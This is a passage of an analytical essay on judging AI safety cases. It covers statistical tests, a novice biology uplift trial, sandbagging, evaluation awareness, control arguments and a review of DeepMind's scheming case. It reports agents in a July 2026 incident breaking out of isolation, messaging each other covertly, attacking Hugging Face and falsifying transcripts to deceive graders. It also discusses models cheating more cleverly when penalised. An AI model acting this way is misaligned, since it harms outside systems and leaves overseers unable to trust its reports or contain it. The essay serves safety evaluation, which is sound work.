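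An equivalence test removes this incentive. Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest effect they would consider unimportant. They then assume that the true effect is at least that large, and reject this assumption only if the data would be improbable were it true. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) recommends equivalence tests and confidence intervals to biologists who want to show that a meaningful effect is absent. In a safety case, usually only the upper side of the margin matters, because making attackers less effective does no harm.

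Suppose 5% of people complete a dangerous task without a model and 6% complete it with the model, and the researchers have set a margin of four percentage points.

| People in each group | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Significant? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | −5.3 to 7.3 points | No | No |
| 1,000 | 1 point | −1.0 to 3.0 points | No | Yes |

Neither trial shows a significant difference, but only the larger one gives good reason to believe that any effect is smaller than the margin. The smaller trial does not rule out that the model more than doubles the success rate.

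Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm, so statisticians can't do it alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused disease outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Anyone who considers a doubling unacceptable would need a margin below five, and probably well below.

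### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The largest published trial of this kind for biology is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group, of 77 people, could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

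The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks. They worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

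In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that was not significant. This is weak evidence for a developer to cite that the models don't help, because the trial had little power to detect help with the full sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to finish. So few people did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

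These figures are detection powers, so they can be used in the earlier formula. Suppose there is a 20% probability that the models double the odds of success, and that otherwise they have no effect. With a 5% false alarm rate, the non-significant result lowers that probability to about 14%. For a tripling of the odds, the same 20% falls to about 7%. The result is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't bring either probability below 5%.

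The other results suggest that the LLMs helped somewhat. In the LLM group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The LLM group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, although fewer of its members completed the DNA assembly task.

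To use more of this information, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after the trial, knowing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance.

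Whether the trial supports an absence claim depends on how large an effect the claim rules out. The 85% figure in the table below comes from Hong and colleagues. The other two are rough calculations from their interval that assume the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Claim about mid-2025 LLMs and a typical task | Weak standard, with a 5% level | Strong standard |
|---|---|---|
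| They do not help novices at all | Met | Not met: there is about an 85% chance that they help |
| They less than double novices' success | Met | Some positive reason, at about 87%, but short of 95% |
| They less than triple novices' success | Met | Good positive reason, at about 99% |

All three claims meet the weak standard, including the one that is probably false. Under the strong standard, a developer could use the trial to argue that the models didn't triple novices' success, but not that they had no effect. Even the claim about tripling would be stronger if the margin had been set in advance. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to find out whether LLMs improve performance, and anyone who chooses a margin now already knows which margins the interval fits inside.

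The trial also covers only part of the route to harm, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, one of the people who ran the trial warns that it directly covers only one threat, novices doing laboratory work, and may underestimate what the models can do in the real world. He also says that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Both points are fair, since the experts had been relying mainly on written tests.

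The age of the models is a more serious limitation for a safety case written now. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. As of early October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is recent, but it covers work at a computer rather than in a laboratory.

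The novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* worked with several models for up to 13 hours, improved substantially, and beat experts on several of the tests.

Newer models might also help novices more in the laboratory by giving better advice, if novices in the trial failed partly because of bad advice. SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the LLMs and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Hong and colleagues also report that the models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. A developer who cites the trial for a 2026 model therefore has to argue separately that the new model helps novices no more than the old ones did. Without that argument, the claim about the new model still meets the weak standard, but the trial gives it little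 support under the strong one.

### How inability arguments go wrong

Weak elicitation is the most direct problem, because testers who stop too early may mistake their own limits for the model's. Test records often show signs of it. Scores may still be rising with each round of better prompts, or transcripts may show that the model failed because a tool crashed, time ran out or the model refused the request. Goemans and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers read the transcripts of individual runs, and that testers watch public leaderboards for techniques they haven't tried. Some gaps will remain, because a state might have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, and a model that sandbags may hide its ability from even careful testers.

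People's skill at using the model also matters. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. Participants who used the LLMs more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone might not have changed the result, but better training in how to use the models could have.

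Unrepresentative tasks can make a system look more or less dangerous than it is. According to METR's post, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet access to o3 and similar models did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core sequence. A written test that overstates the danger in this way leads to unnecessary caution, but a task that a dangerous system could fail is worse for an absence claim. OpenAI's diagnosis test had this problem because some of its tasks turned out to be unsolvable. To detect such tasks, reviewers can check whether skilled people also fail them, or whether a model fails supposedly easy tasks but passes harder ones.

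Developers also have a commercial reason to choose tasks that their model does badly on. A reviewer should be suspicious if the developer dropped or replaced tasks after seeing early scores, or can't explain how it chose them. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the selection. Outsiders may also notice that the developer left out a route to harm, an omission that can't be detected from scores on the existing tasks.

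Later improvements can make a sound result obsolete. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. This works only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't suit models whose weights are public. For those, the developer has to allow in advance for better scaffolding and further training by anyone who downloads the model.

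Repeating the test is the simplest way to notice that a result is out of date. Suppose a model scored 15% against a threshold of 30%, and the same model scores 25% six months later with new tools. The original claim may still be true, but its safety margin has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 5. The developer should then repeat the full elicitation before relying on the claim again, even if the claim's stated period has not ended.

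## Showing that a dangerous tendency is absent

A model that is good at breaking into computers will usually do well on a test of that skill, so the test tends to reveal the hazard. But a model inclined to deceive its testers may behave honestly for as long as the test lasts, in which case the hazard itself makes the test less likely to detect it.

A dangerous tendency is hard to rule out if it can change under observation. This applies above all to deception, scheming and sandbagging, and a long record of good behaviour is not enough to show that a model lacks any of them. Many other bad tendencies are easier to measure. For example, a coding assistant that carelessly reports tests it never ran will do so whether or not anyone is checking, so the developer can measure how often it does this by checking a large sample of its reports.

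### When the hazard hides from the test

Sandbagging also weakens inability arguments, because a model may score low only because it held back. In the earlier example, 20% of models have a dangerous capability and a test catches 90% of those. If one in ten of the dangerous models sandbags, the test catches only 81% of them, and the probability that a model with a clean result has the capability rises from 2.4% to 4.5%.

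A model can deliberately behave differently on tests only if it can tell them from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and look for signs of it in the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that such signs rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. A single run is weak evidence about other models, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

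More recent evidence comes from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and that they researched ways to falsify those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. This figure isn't comparable with the 2025 percentages, which measured signs of awareness rather than attempts to act on it. But the falsifications show that agents may change their behaviour because they wrongly believe they will be examined.

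Test evidence is weakened only to a limited extent if a model occasionally recognises that it is being tested. A model that recognises a fifth of its tests, and behaves well on those, can still reveal the hazard on the other four fifths. The evidence is much weaker if the model recognises 90% of its tests. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without bad behaviour would normally put the rate of bad behaviour below about 1 in 10,000. But only the 3,000 unrecognised trials would be evidence about real use, so the bound for real use would be about 1 in 1,000.

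More trials don't help against a system that recognises every test. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models have the hazard, and that each new test catches half of the hazardous models that earlier tests missed. The last column shows the results if 20 of the 200 would pass any test of this kind.

| Clean tests in a row | Probability of the hazard if tests can catch every hazardous model | Probability if 10% of hazardous models pass every test |
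|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

If q is the probability of the hazard before testing and e is the share of hazardous systems that would pass every test, clean results can never bring the probability below

qe / (qe + 1 − q)

With q at 20% and e at 10%, the limit is 2.4%, however many tests the developer runs. To bring the limit below 5%, the developer would have to show that e is less than about 21%. For a limit below 1%, e would have to be less than about 4%. Clean test results can't establish the value of e, because a dangerous system that passes every test produces the same record as a harmless one. A new kind of test lowers the limit only if it catches some of the dangerous systems that the old kind always misses.

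### Reasons to expect good behaviour

The developer therefore needs evidence other than good behaviour on tests. Researchers have proposed several kinds, and each depends on assumptions that the developer would have to defend in the safety case.

A model can't scheme if it lacks an ability that scheming requires. DeepMind's scheming safety case was based on this idea, which turns a question about a tendency into one about a capability. The argument assumes that the ability really is necessary and that the model did not fail the test on purpose. As Uuk and colleagues point out, sandbagging requires a model to recognise an evaluation, so a model with no awareness of its situation could not deliberately fail a test of that awareness. However, the same low score could also come from a model with plenty of awareness that failed on purpose.

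Arguments that rely on a model lacking some ability also stop working as models improve. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes such an argument for the model that imitates human judges, but leaves open whether it would still work once that model is capable enough.

#### Evidence from training

For the main system, the debate sketch argues from the effects of training. Its example is an agent that does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and returns a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. The risk is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

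The argument has four steps:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that point honest answers win, so the system makes mistakes in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. Further training during use stops this share from growing.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

If every step holds, the developer has an upper limit on the rate of dishonest answers without having to catch the system lying. The limit would apply even to answers that no human could check directly.

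The first step fails if a system avoids certain winning strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, the counterpart of sandbagging. According to the sketch, this step needs a guarantee against it, but nobody yet knows how to provide a robust one. The second step fails if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. It also depends on the judges, whose random errors should cancel out over many debates. But if the judges share a bias, training would reward answers that exploit it.

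The fourth step requires more than a low average rate of bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, an average of 1% are bad, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions in the same run. Ten bad actions in every run would be harmless, but the same average allows 1,000 bad actions over 100 runs, and a scheming system might concentrate 50 of them in one run. The sketch relies on frequent retraining and on resetting the datacentre to prevent this. According to the sketch, separate runs of the same system might still coordinate, and the whole argument is not strong with current techniques, though future research could make it much stronger.

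Evidence from training can also weaken the case that a model lacks a dangerous tendency. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, it found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during training. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious.

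In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, argued that models penalised for cheating sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly. Suppose a developer catches a model cheating on 10% of tasks, penalises it, and then catches it on 2%. The model may be cheating less, or it may be cheating as often as before while the monitors catch a fifth as many cases. To count the fall as a positive reason, the developer must show that the monitors still catch the same share of cheating.

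#### Evidence from inside the model

A developer can also examine a model's internal calculations, such as by using a detector that flags patterns linked to deception. To measure the detector's power, researchers can deliberately train models, called model organisms, to have the bad tendency. If the detector flags 95 of 100 model organisms, its power is about 95% for models of that kind. Its power to find a tendency that arose by accident depends on how similar models with that tendency are internally to the model organisms, and researchers would need confirmed accidental cases to measure it.

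Even an imperfect detector could be valuable, because it might catch systems that pass every behavioural test. If it caught half of them in the earlier example, the limit would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%. But understanding a model's internals doesn't guarantee that a developer can predict what it will do in a complicated setting. Uuk and colleagues draw an analogy with a virus, because knowing its mechanism isn't enough to predict how it will spread through a population.

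A model's chain of thought is easier to read. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident wrote very explicitly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the automated grader. Reading those chains of thought would therefore have had a real chance of detecting the attempts, though perhaps less of one with a model such as Astra, which controls its chain of thought better.

#### A documented rationale

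In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) propose a standard for AI in healthcare that covers a system's whole history. A developer would set out the values the system should follow, show how training instils them, and describe the oversight that would detect problems after release. They model the standard on biological plausibility, the requirement that a medical product's claimed effect has a credible causal explanation. Their example is TheraGPT, a fictional therapy product.

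Oversight matters for such a product because some harms build up slowly. A user may become dependent on the system over several months even though no single reply looks dangerous. A filter that checks one message at a time is very unlikely to detect this, so Williams and colleagues want developers to follow conversations over many sessions.

Williams and colleagues define alignment plausibility as a demonstration that an AI model's values, training and oversight are "consistent with safe and positive outcomes". Consistency alone would meet only the weak standard, because a well-written statement of values is consistent with good behaviour even if training failed to instil those values. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen. Developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers during training, and if the judge has the same faults, it may fail to correct them.

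Williams and colleagues also ask for evidence, before and after release, that the system follows its stated values in practice. Under the strong standard, the claim that a dangerous tendency is absent would depend mainly on this evidence. They admit that the science of measuring alignment is much less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility, and that the field is worse at arguing for trust than for inability or control. They want regulators to adopt the standard now so that developers have a reason to build better methods. That is a good reason to require the documents, but it does not justify accepting their claim that the tendency is absent.

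### What the published studies support

Uuk and colleagues' review of evidence on loss of control, published in October 2026, gives an idea of how far the research had come. They made 25 assessments of 19 studies, some of which covered more than one property. Three of the reviewers scored each assessment on whether the study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in real use. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided.

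Evidence counted as "speculative" if any score was "insufficient", weak if most scores were cautious, and strong if most were reasonable. Whether the property was "plausible" or "implausible" then depended on the direction of the result. The reviewers combined these judgements into a grade for each property, and worked out how the grades would change with a stricter or more lenient rater.

| Property | Strict | Reviewers' own grade | Lenient |
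|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that merely matched the intended one in training), persuasion, reward hacking and self-preservation | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
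| Situational awareness | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Every grade depends on the rater to some extent, but only the grade for situational awareness changes direction. Strategic deception is the only property that a strict rater would still call weakly plausible. It also has the most evidence, with seven assessments, although both studies that tested for sandbagging were graded speculative.

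A developer could easily misread these grades. "Weakly plausible" means that there is limited evidence for the hazard, so it counts against the claim that the hazard is absent. This differs from the weak plausibility that an absence claim has when nothing rules it out. The grade that favours absence is "weakly implausible", which means that there was some positive reason to believe that models lacked situational awareness. That meets the strong standard at its lowest level.

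Even that reason applies only to models released up to mid-2025. The best study behind it was DeepMind's own, and it tested models in a constrained setting. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, so the collection probably contains too many striking positive results. But no study scored "reasonable" on whether its results would hold in real use. A realistic test for the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible, because it would give a model a real chance to escape. The evidence on those properties may therefore stay weak whether or not models have them.

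### What the Hugging Face incident refutes

In July 2026, agents behaved in the real world in some of the ways researchers had mostly seen in artificial settings. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

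METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that compromised parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. Many of the agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

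One such attack refutes the claim that these models never attack outside systems, however many clean tests came before it. But it refutes only claims that cover the conditions in which it happened. The attack involved mainly a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but also GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. The same claim about the public version of GPT-5.6, with all its safeguards, could still be true if those safeguards make enough of a difference.

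OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software customers use could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. However, the remaining rate depends on the original rate. If the original rate were 5%, a hundredfold reduction would leave a rate of 1 in 2,000, and a million similar tasks would still lead to about 500 attacks.

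#### The rate depends on what the developer counts

Agents joined the attack after reading messages from others, so the 700 attackers' actions are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. Dividing 700 by the number of agents gives a rate of 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 0.8% if it launched 90,000, but neither figure describes what an agent would do by itself. A developer that had tested each agent alone might have measured a very low rate and missed how quickly the behaviour could spread.

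A developer who claims that agents lack a dangerous tendency should therefore state whether the claimed rate is per agent, per task or per deployment. Suppose the developer has run 100 comparable rounds of testing, each with many agents, and one round led to an attack like this. The best estimate is 1% per round, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 4.7%, even if the rate per agent looks tiny.

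The rate also depends on the task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them work longer. A low rate on short, solvable tasks would therefore be weak evidence of a low rate when a model spends days on an impossible task, and customers sometimes set impossible tasks.

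#### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents, but parts of this combination had appeared earlier. On 8 May, an agent in a training run could not reach files it needed and tried to get around its lack of internet access. Within a week, agents were leaving messages for one another. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

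Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents had understood the significance of the messages. OpenAI now says that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

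ExploitGym measured a capability, and OpenAI built a test of the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure only after the incident. A claim in June that its models lacked this tendency therefore could not have relied on such a test. The training records already contained evidence of the tendency, but OpenAI did not measure its growth until later, when it knew what to look for. In June, a claim that the tendency was absent might have seemed to meet the weak standard because nobody had put that evidence together.

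The incident is weaker evidence of scheming than of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Christiano argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He thinks the main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

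A safety case can use the incident without settling the agents' motives. "The model does not attack systems outside its task" is a claim about behaviour that observers can check, and a developer should state it separately from any claim about hidden goals. The figures are less certain than the attack itself, because METR had three people at OpenAI for six days, and they had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable.

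### Why nobody may be able to rule out scheming soon

Suppose a company wants the probability that a very capable system causes a catastrophe to be below 0.25%, and assumes that a scheming system would cause one. The company initially puts the probability of scheming at 20%. Favourable evidence from behavioural tests, experiments with model organisms and the system's training history then reduces it to 3%. This would be a very good result, but reaching 0.25% would require another piece of evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. None of the methods described above can yet reliably provide such evidence.

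The result also depends heavily on the reviewer's starting probability. The same evidence would lower a starting probability of 50% to about 11%, and one of 5% to about 0.7%. There is no agreed base rate for scheming that could settle which starting point is right.

None of this means that the system is probably scheming. A company may correctly believe that its system is 80% likely to be harmless and have no way to show anything stronger. It could use earlier AI systems to speed up the research, but it would then have to show that those systems had not sabotaged the work, which is the problem the debate sketch is meant to solve.

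The best reply is that a safety case has to limit harm, which it can do without ruling out scheming. If there is a 3% chance that the system schemes, and controls would fail to stop a scheming system 8% of the time, the probability of catastrophe is 0.24%. Developers can test controls without knowing the system's tendencies, because in a control argument they assume that it is scheming. They can also restrict the system to settings in which a few failures do little damage. The debate sketch adds that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each has flaws.

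This reply is convincing for limited uses of systems that a red team can still imitate, but less so for the most capable systems. The claim that controls would stop a scheming system 92% of the time is itself an absence claim, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped their isolation through previously unknown software flaws. The arguments may also not be independent, since a system able to deceive its testers might also get past its monitors. A developer of such a system may have some positive reason to believe that it does not scheme, and can say how strong that reason is, but should not claim on present evidence to have ruled scheming out.

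## Reviewing a finished case for absence

Google DeepMind made a strong claim about scheming in May 2025, when Mary Phuong and colleagues argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each had spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the review method they used, so their work demonstrates the method but doesn't test it independently.

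A reviewer can work in six steps: specify the claim and its scope, list the routes to harm, search for defeaters, weigh the evidence, build the best opposing case, and state which standard the claim meets. The reviewer should list the routes before studying the developer's list, because someone who has already studied it will tend to think of the same ones.

### DeepMind's argument

The argument has two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to match their skill to succeed. In the second, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at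 least one of the two abilities.

The evidence that the model lacks stealth and situational awareness capabilities came from 16 tests, which the external review describes. Five tested stealth. For example, the model had to delete the traces of its own actions, get forbidden content past an automated monitor, or sway a person's decision without being detected. The other eleven tested situational awareness. In nine of these, the model had to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. The remaining two involved a broken tool and information in log files.

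DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse than humans at the stealth tasks and failed the awareness tasks. Less reassuringly, the models swayed 35% to 56% of human decisions without being detected.

### No credible doubts

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues applied to a cyber safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call the method's aim indefeasibility. The people responsible for a case must have dealt with every doubt they identified, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Some doubt always remains, but they may consciously accept it once they have examined it.

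In the cyber case, the claim that monitoring detects all new kinds of attack within a day had an open defeater. Barrett and colleagues explain that a developer can show such a defeater is mistaken, change the system to deal with it, or perhaps rework the case so that the defeater becomes a risk the developer openly accepts. If the doubt is significant and the developer can neither remove nor reduce it, the main claim fails.

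Assurance 2.0 treats an open doubt differently from either plausibility standard:

| What the reviewer finds | Weak standard | Strong standard | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked for the hazard | Met | Not met, unless background evidence supports the absence | Not met |
| The model may have sandbagged, but nobody knows | Met | Met only if confidence stays above the threshold despite the doubt | Not met until somebody answers the doubt or knowingly accepts it |
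| Every known doubt has an answer | Met | Met if the evidence gives enough confidence | Met if the evidence is strong enough and the search for doubts was thorough |

Under the weak standard, a doubter must nearly prove that the hazard is present, whereas under Assurance 2.0 a credible unanswered question is enough to stop the claim from being accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a finished case establishes "not merely its plausibility but its soundness and indefeasibility". They also say that the premises of a case need only be "reasonable or plausible", but they mean that the evidence for each premise has crossed a threshold, which is close to the strong standard.

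Under Assurance 2.0, a case is no longer indefeasible if there may be doubts nobody knows about. Taken literally, this would fail every case about a frontier AI model, because nobody can show that a search for doubts was complete. In practice the requirement covers only "credible" doubts, and reviewers will disagree about which doubts are credible. Assurance 2.0 is therefore most useful as a duty to search for doubts and record the answers. A reviewer still needs the strong standard, with its stated level of confidence, to decide how much doubt is too much.

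### Fix the claim and its scope

A reviewer should start by writing down the developer's claim and the decision it is meant to support. DeepMind's text is mostly about severe harm through scheming, but the main claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which also covers accidents and misuse. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, assuming that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

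The reviewers could not tell what decision the case was meant to support. Google's published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but Google's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. They listed fourteen possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation, and then judged the case as if it supported deployment. That is a demanding standard, because a research paper can be valuable even if it gives only a little reason to believe its conclusion, but a company needs much more before relying on that conclusion to deploy a model.

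The reviewer also has to decide what "the model" refers to. DeepMind had not described the whole system, so the reviewers drew their own diagram of it, with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. They judged that DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. A deployed system might have abilities that the language model lacks. For example, its memory could let it learn about its surroundings over many sessions, whereas most of the awareness tests lasted only one session.

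### List the routes to harm

The reviewers then worked out how a model inside Google could cause severe harm. They described four kinds of route:

- A misaligned model that helps to write safety software leaves small gaps in it, and a more capable successor exploits them months later.
- Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems and can't tell when something has gone wrong.
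- A misaligned model learns about its surroundings over time and combines harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence.
- An employee makes a mistake that lets the model do damage, such as giving an agent in a test environment real passwords and open access to the internet.

Employee mistakes are an especially difficult case for DeepMind's argument. The reviewers worked through three examples, and none required stealth or situational awareness. In one, a coding agent changes the settings of a cloud service, its changes pass the automated checks, and a human reviewer approves them without noticing that they make an outage more likely. When demand rises, the service fails for airlines, hospitals and payment companies, which could happen even if the model were honest.

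The reviewers rated all three examples as moderately plausible without extra safeguards, but they had invented the scenarios themselves. Better evidence came less than three months later, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The agents exploited software flaws rather than access that an employee had given them by mistake, but the incident makes it harder to dismiss test environments as a source of danger.

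The list also helps the reviewer decide how much evidence to ask for. The reviewers considered how severe the harm could be, how many people and systems it could reach, and whether anyone could stop it once it began. Google's Android and Chrome each have billions of users, and a scheming model would by definition be hard to notice. The reviewers therefore concluded that the case needed the rigour that the car and aviation industries reserve for their most dangerous failures.

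### Search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters from rebutting ones. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim well enough, for example because there were too few tests. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from ten papers into seven categories that a reviewer can check: faulty logic, changes in operating conditions, poor evidence, poor requirements, weak design, deliberate attack and uncertainty. Most of its examples concern small drones and begin with "unless". For example, a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, unless somebody has forgotten to calibrate the battery monitor. A reviewer can write similar defeaters for an AI system, such as "The model failed the stealth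 tests because it lacks stealth, unless it failed them on purpose." Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories can stop people from thinking of new defeaters, so reviewers should look for defeaters themselves before they consult the list.

Two reviewers each took one branch of DeepMind's case, questioned every element in it, and then criticised each other's work. Their final list has 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of them, including sandbagging, the small number of people in its human comparison, and the possibility that a company under commercial pressure would oversee AI agents less closely than it oversees employees. DeepMind nevertheless expected its case to hold for the near future. Under Assurance 2.0, listing a doubt is only the first step in dealing with it, and the reviewers point out that DeepMind neither estimated the risks that these doubts left open nor explained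 why they were acceptable.

#### Whether harm requires both abilities

Some of the other defeaters are reasons to doubt that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its instructions. A model with awareness but no stealth might openly persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show the model lacks both abilities, not just one.

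This would raise the remaining doubt from 0.25% to almost 10%, with the same test results, if each absence had a 95% probability and the two were independent, as in the earlier example.

#### Whether harm requires exceptional stealth

The reviewers also looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm, since DeepMind's premise is that they cannot. They found the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which released faulty code on 1 August 2012. The code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both companies, a harmful change passed the normal checks even though nobody was hiding anything.

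CrowdStrike is a much better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that one bad change in thousands doesn't mean anyone could get one through on purpose. But a saboteur could imitate the kinds of change that have passed before, and later call the result a mistake. That takes some stealth, though probably less than the most skilled humans have. The premise therefore needs better support than DeepMind gave it. The reviewers describe that support as closer to an intuitive analogy than to evidence.

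#### Whether the model held back

Sandbagging could affect all 16 tests. DeepMind named it as a limitation, but the reviewers say DeepMind gave no reason to think it had not happened and took no measures against it. They also list the "absence of a proof" among the gaps in the case, but no one can currently supply such a proof. Under the strong standard, a reviewer should ask for a reason to think sandbagging is unlikely and an estimate of how much the remaining doubt lowers the tests' detection power.

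### Weigh the evidence for and against

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measuring how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim c and evidence e, one popular measure, by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The measure is close to 1 for very strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

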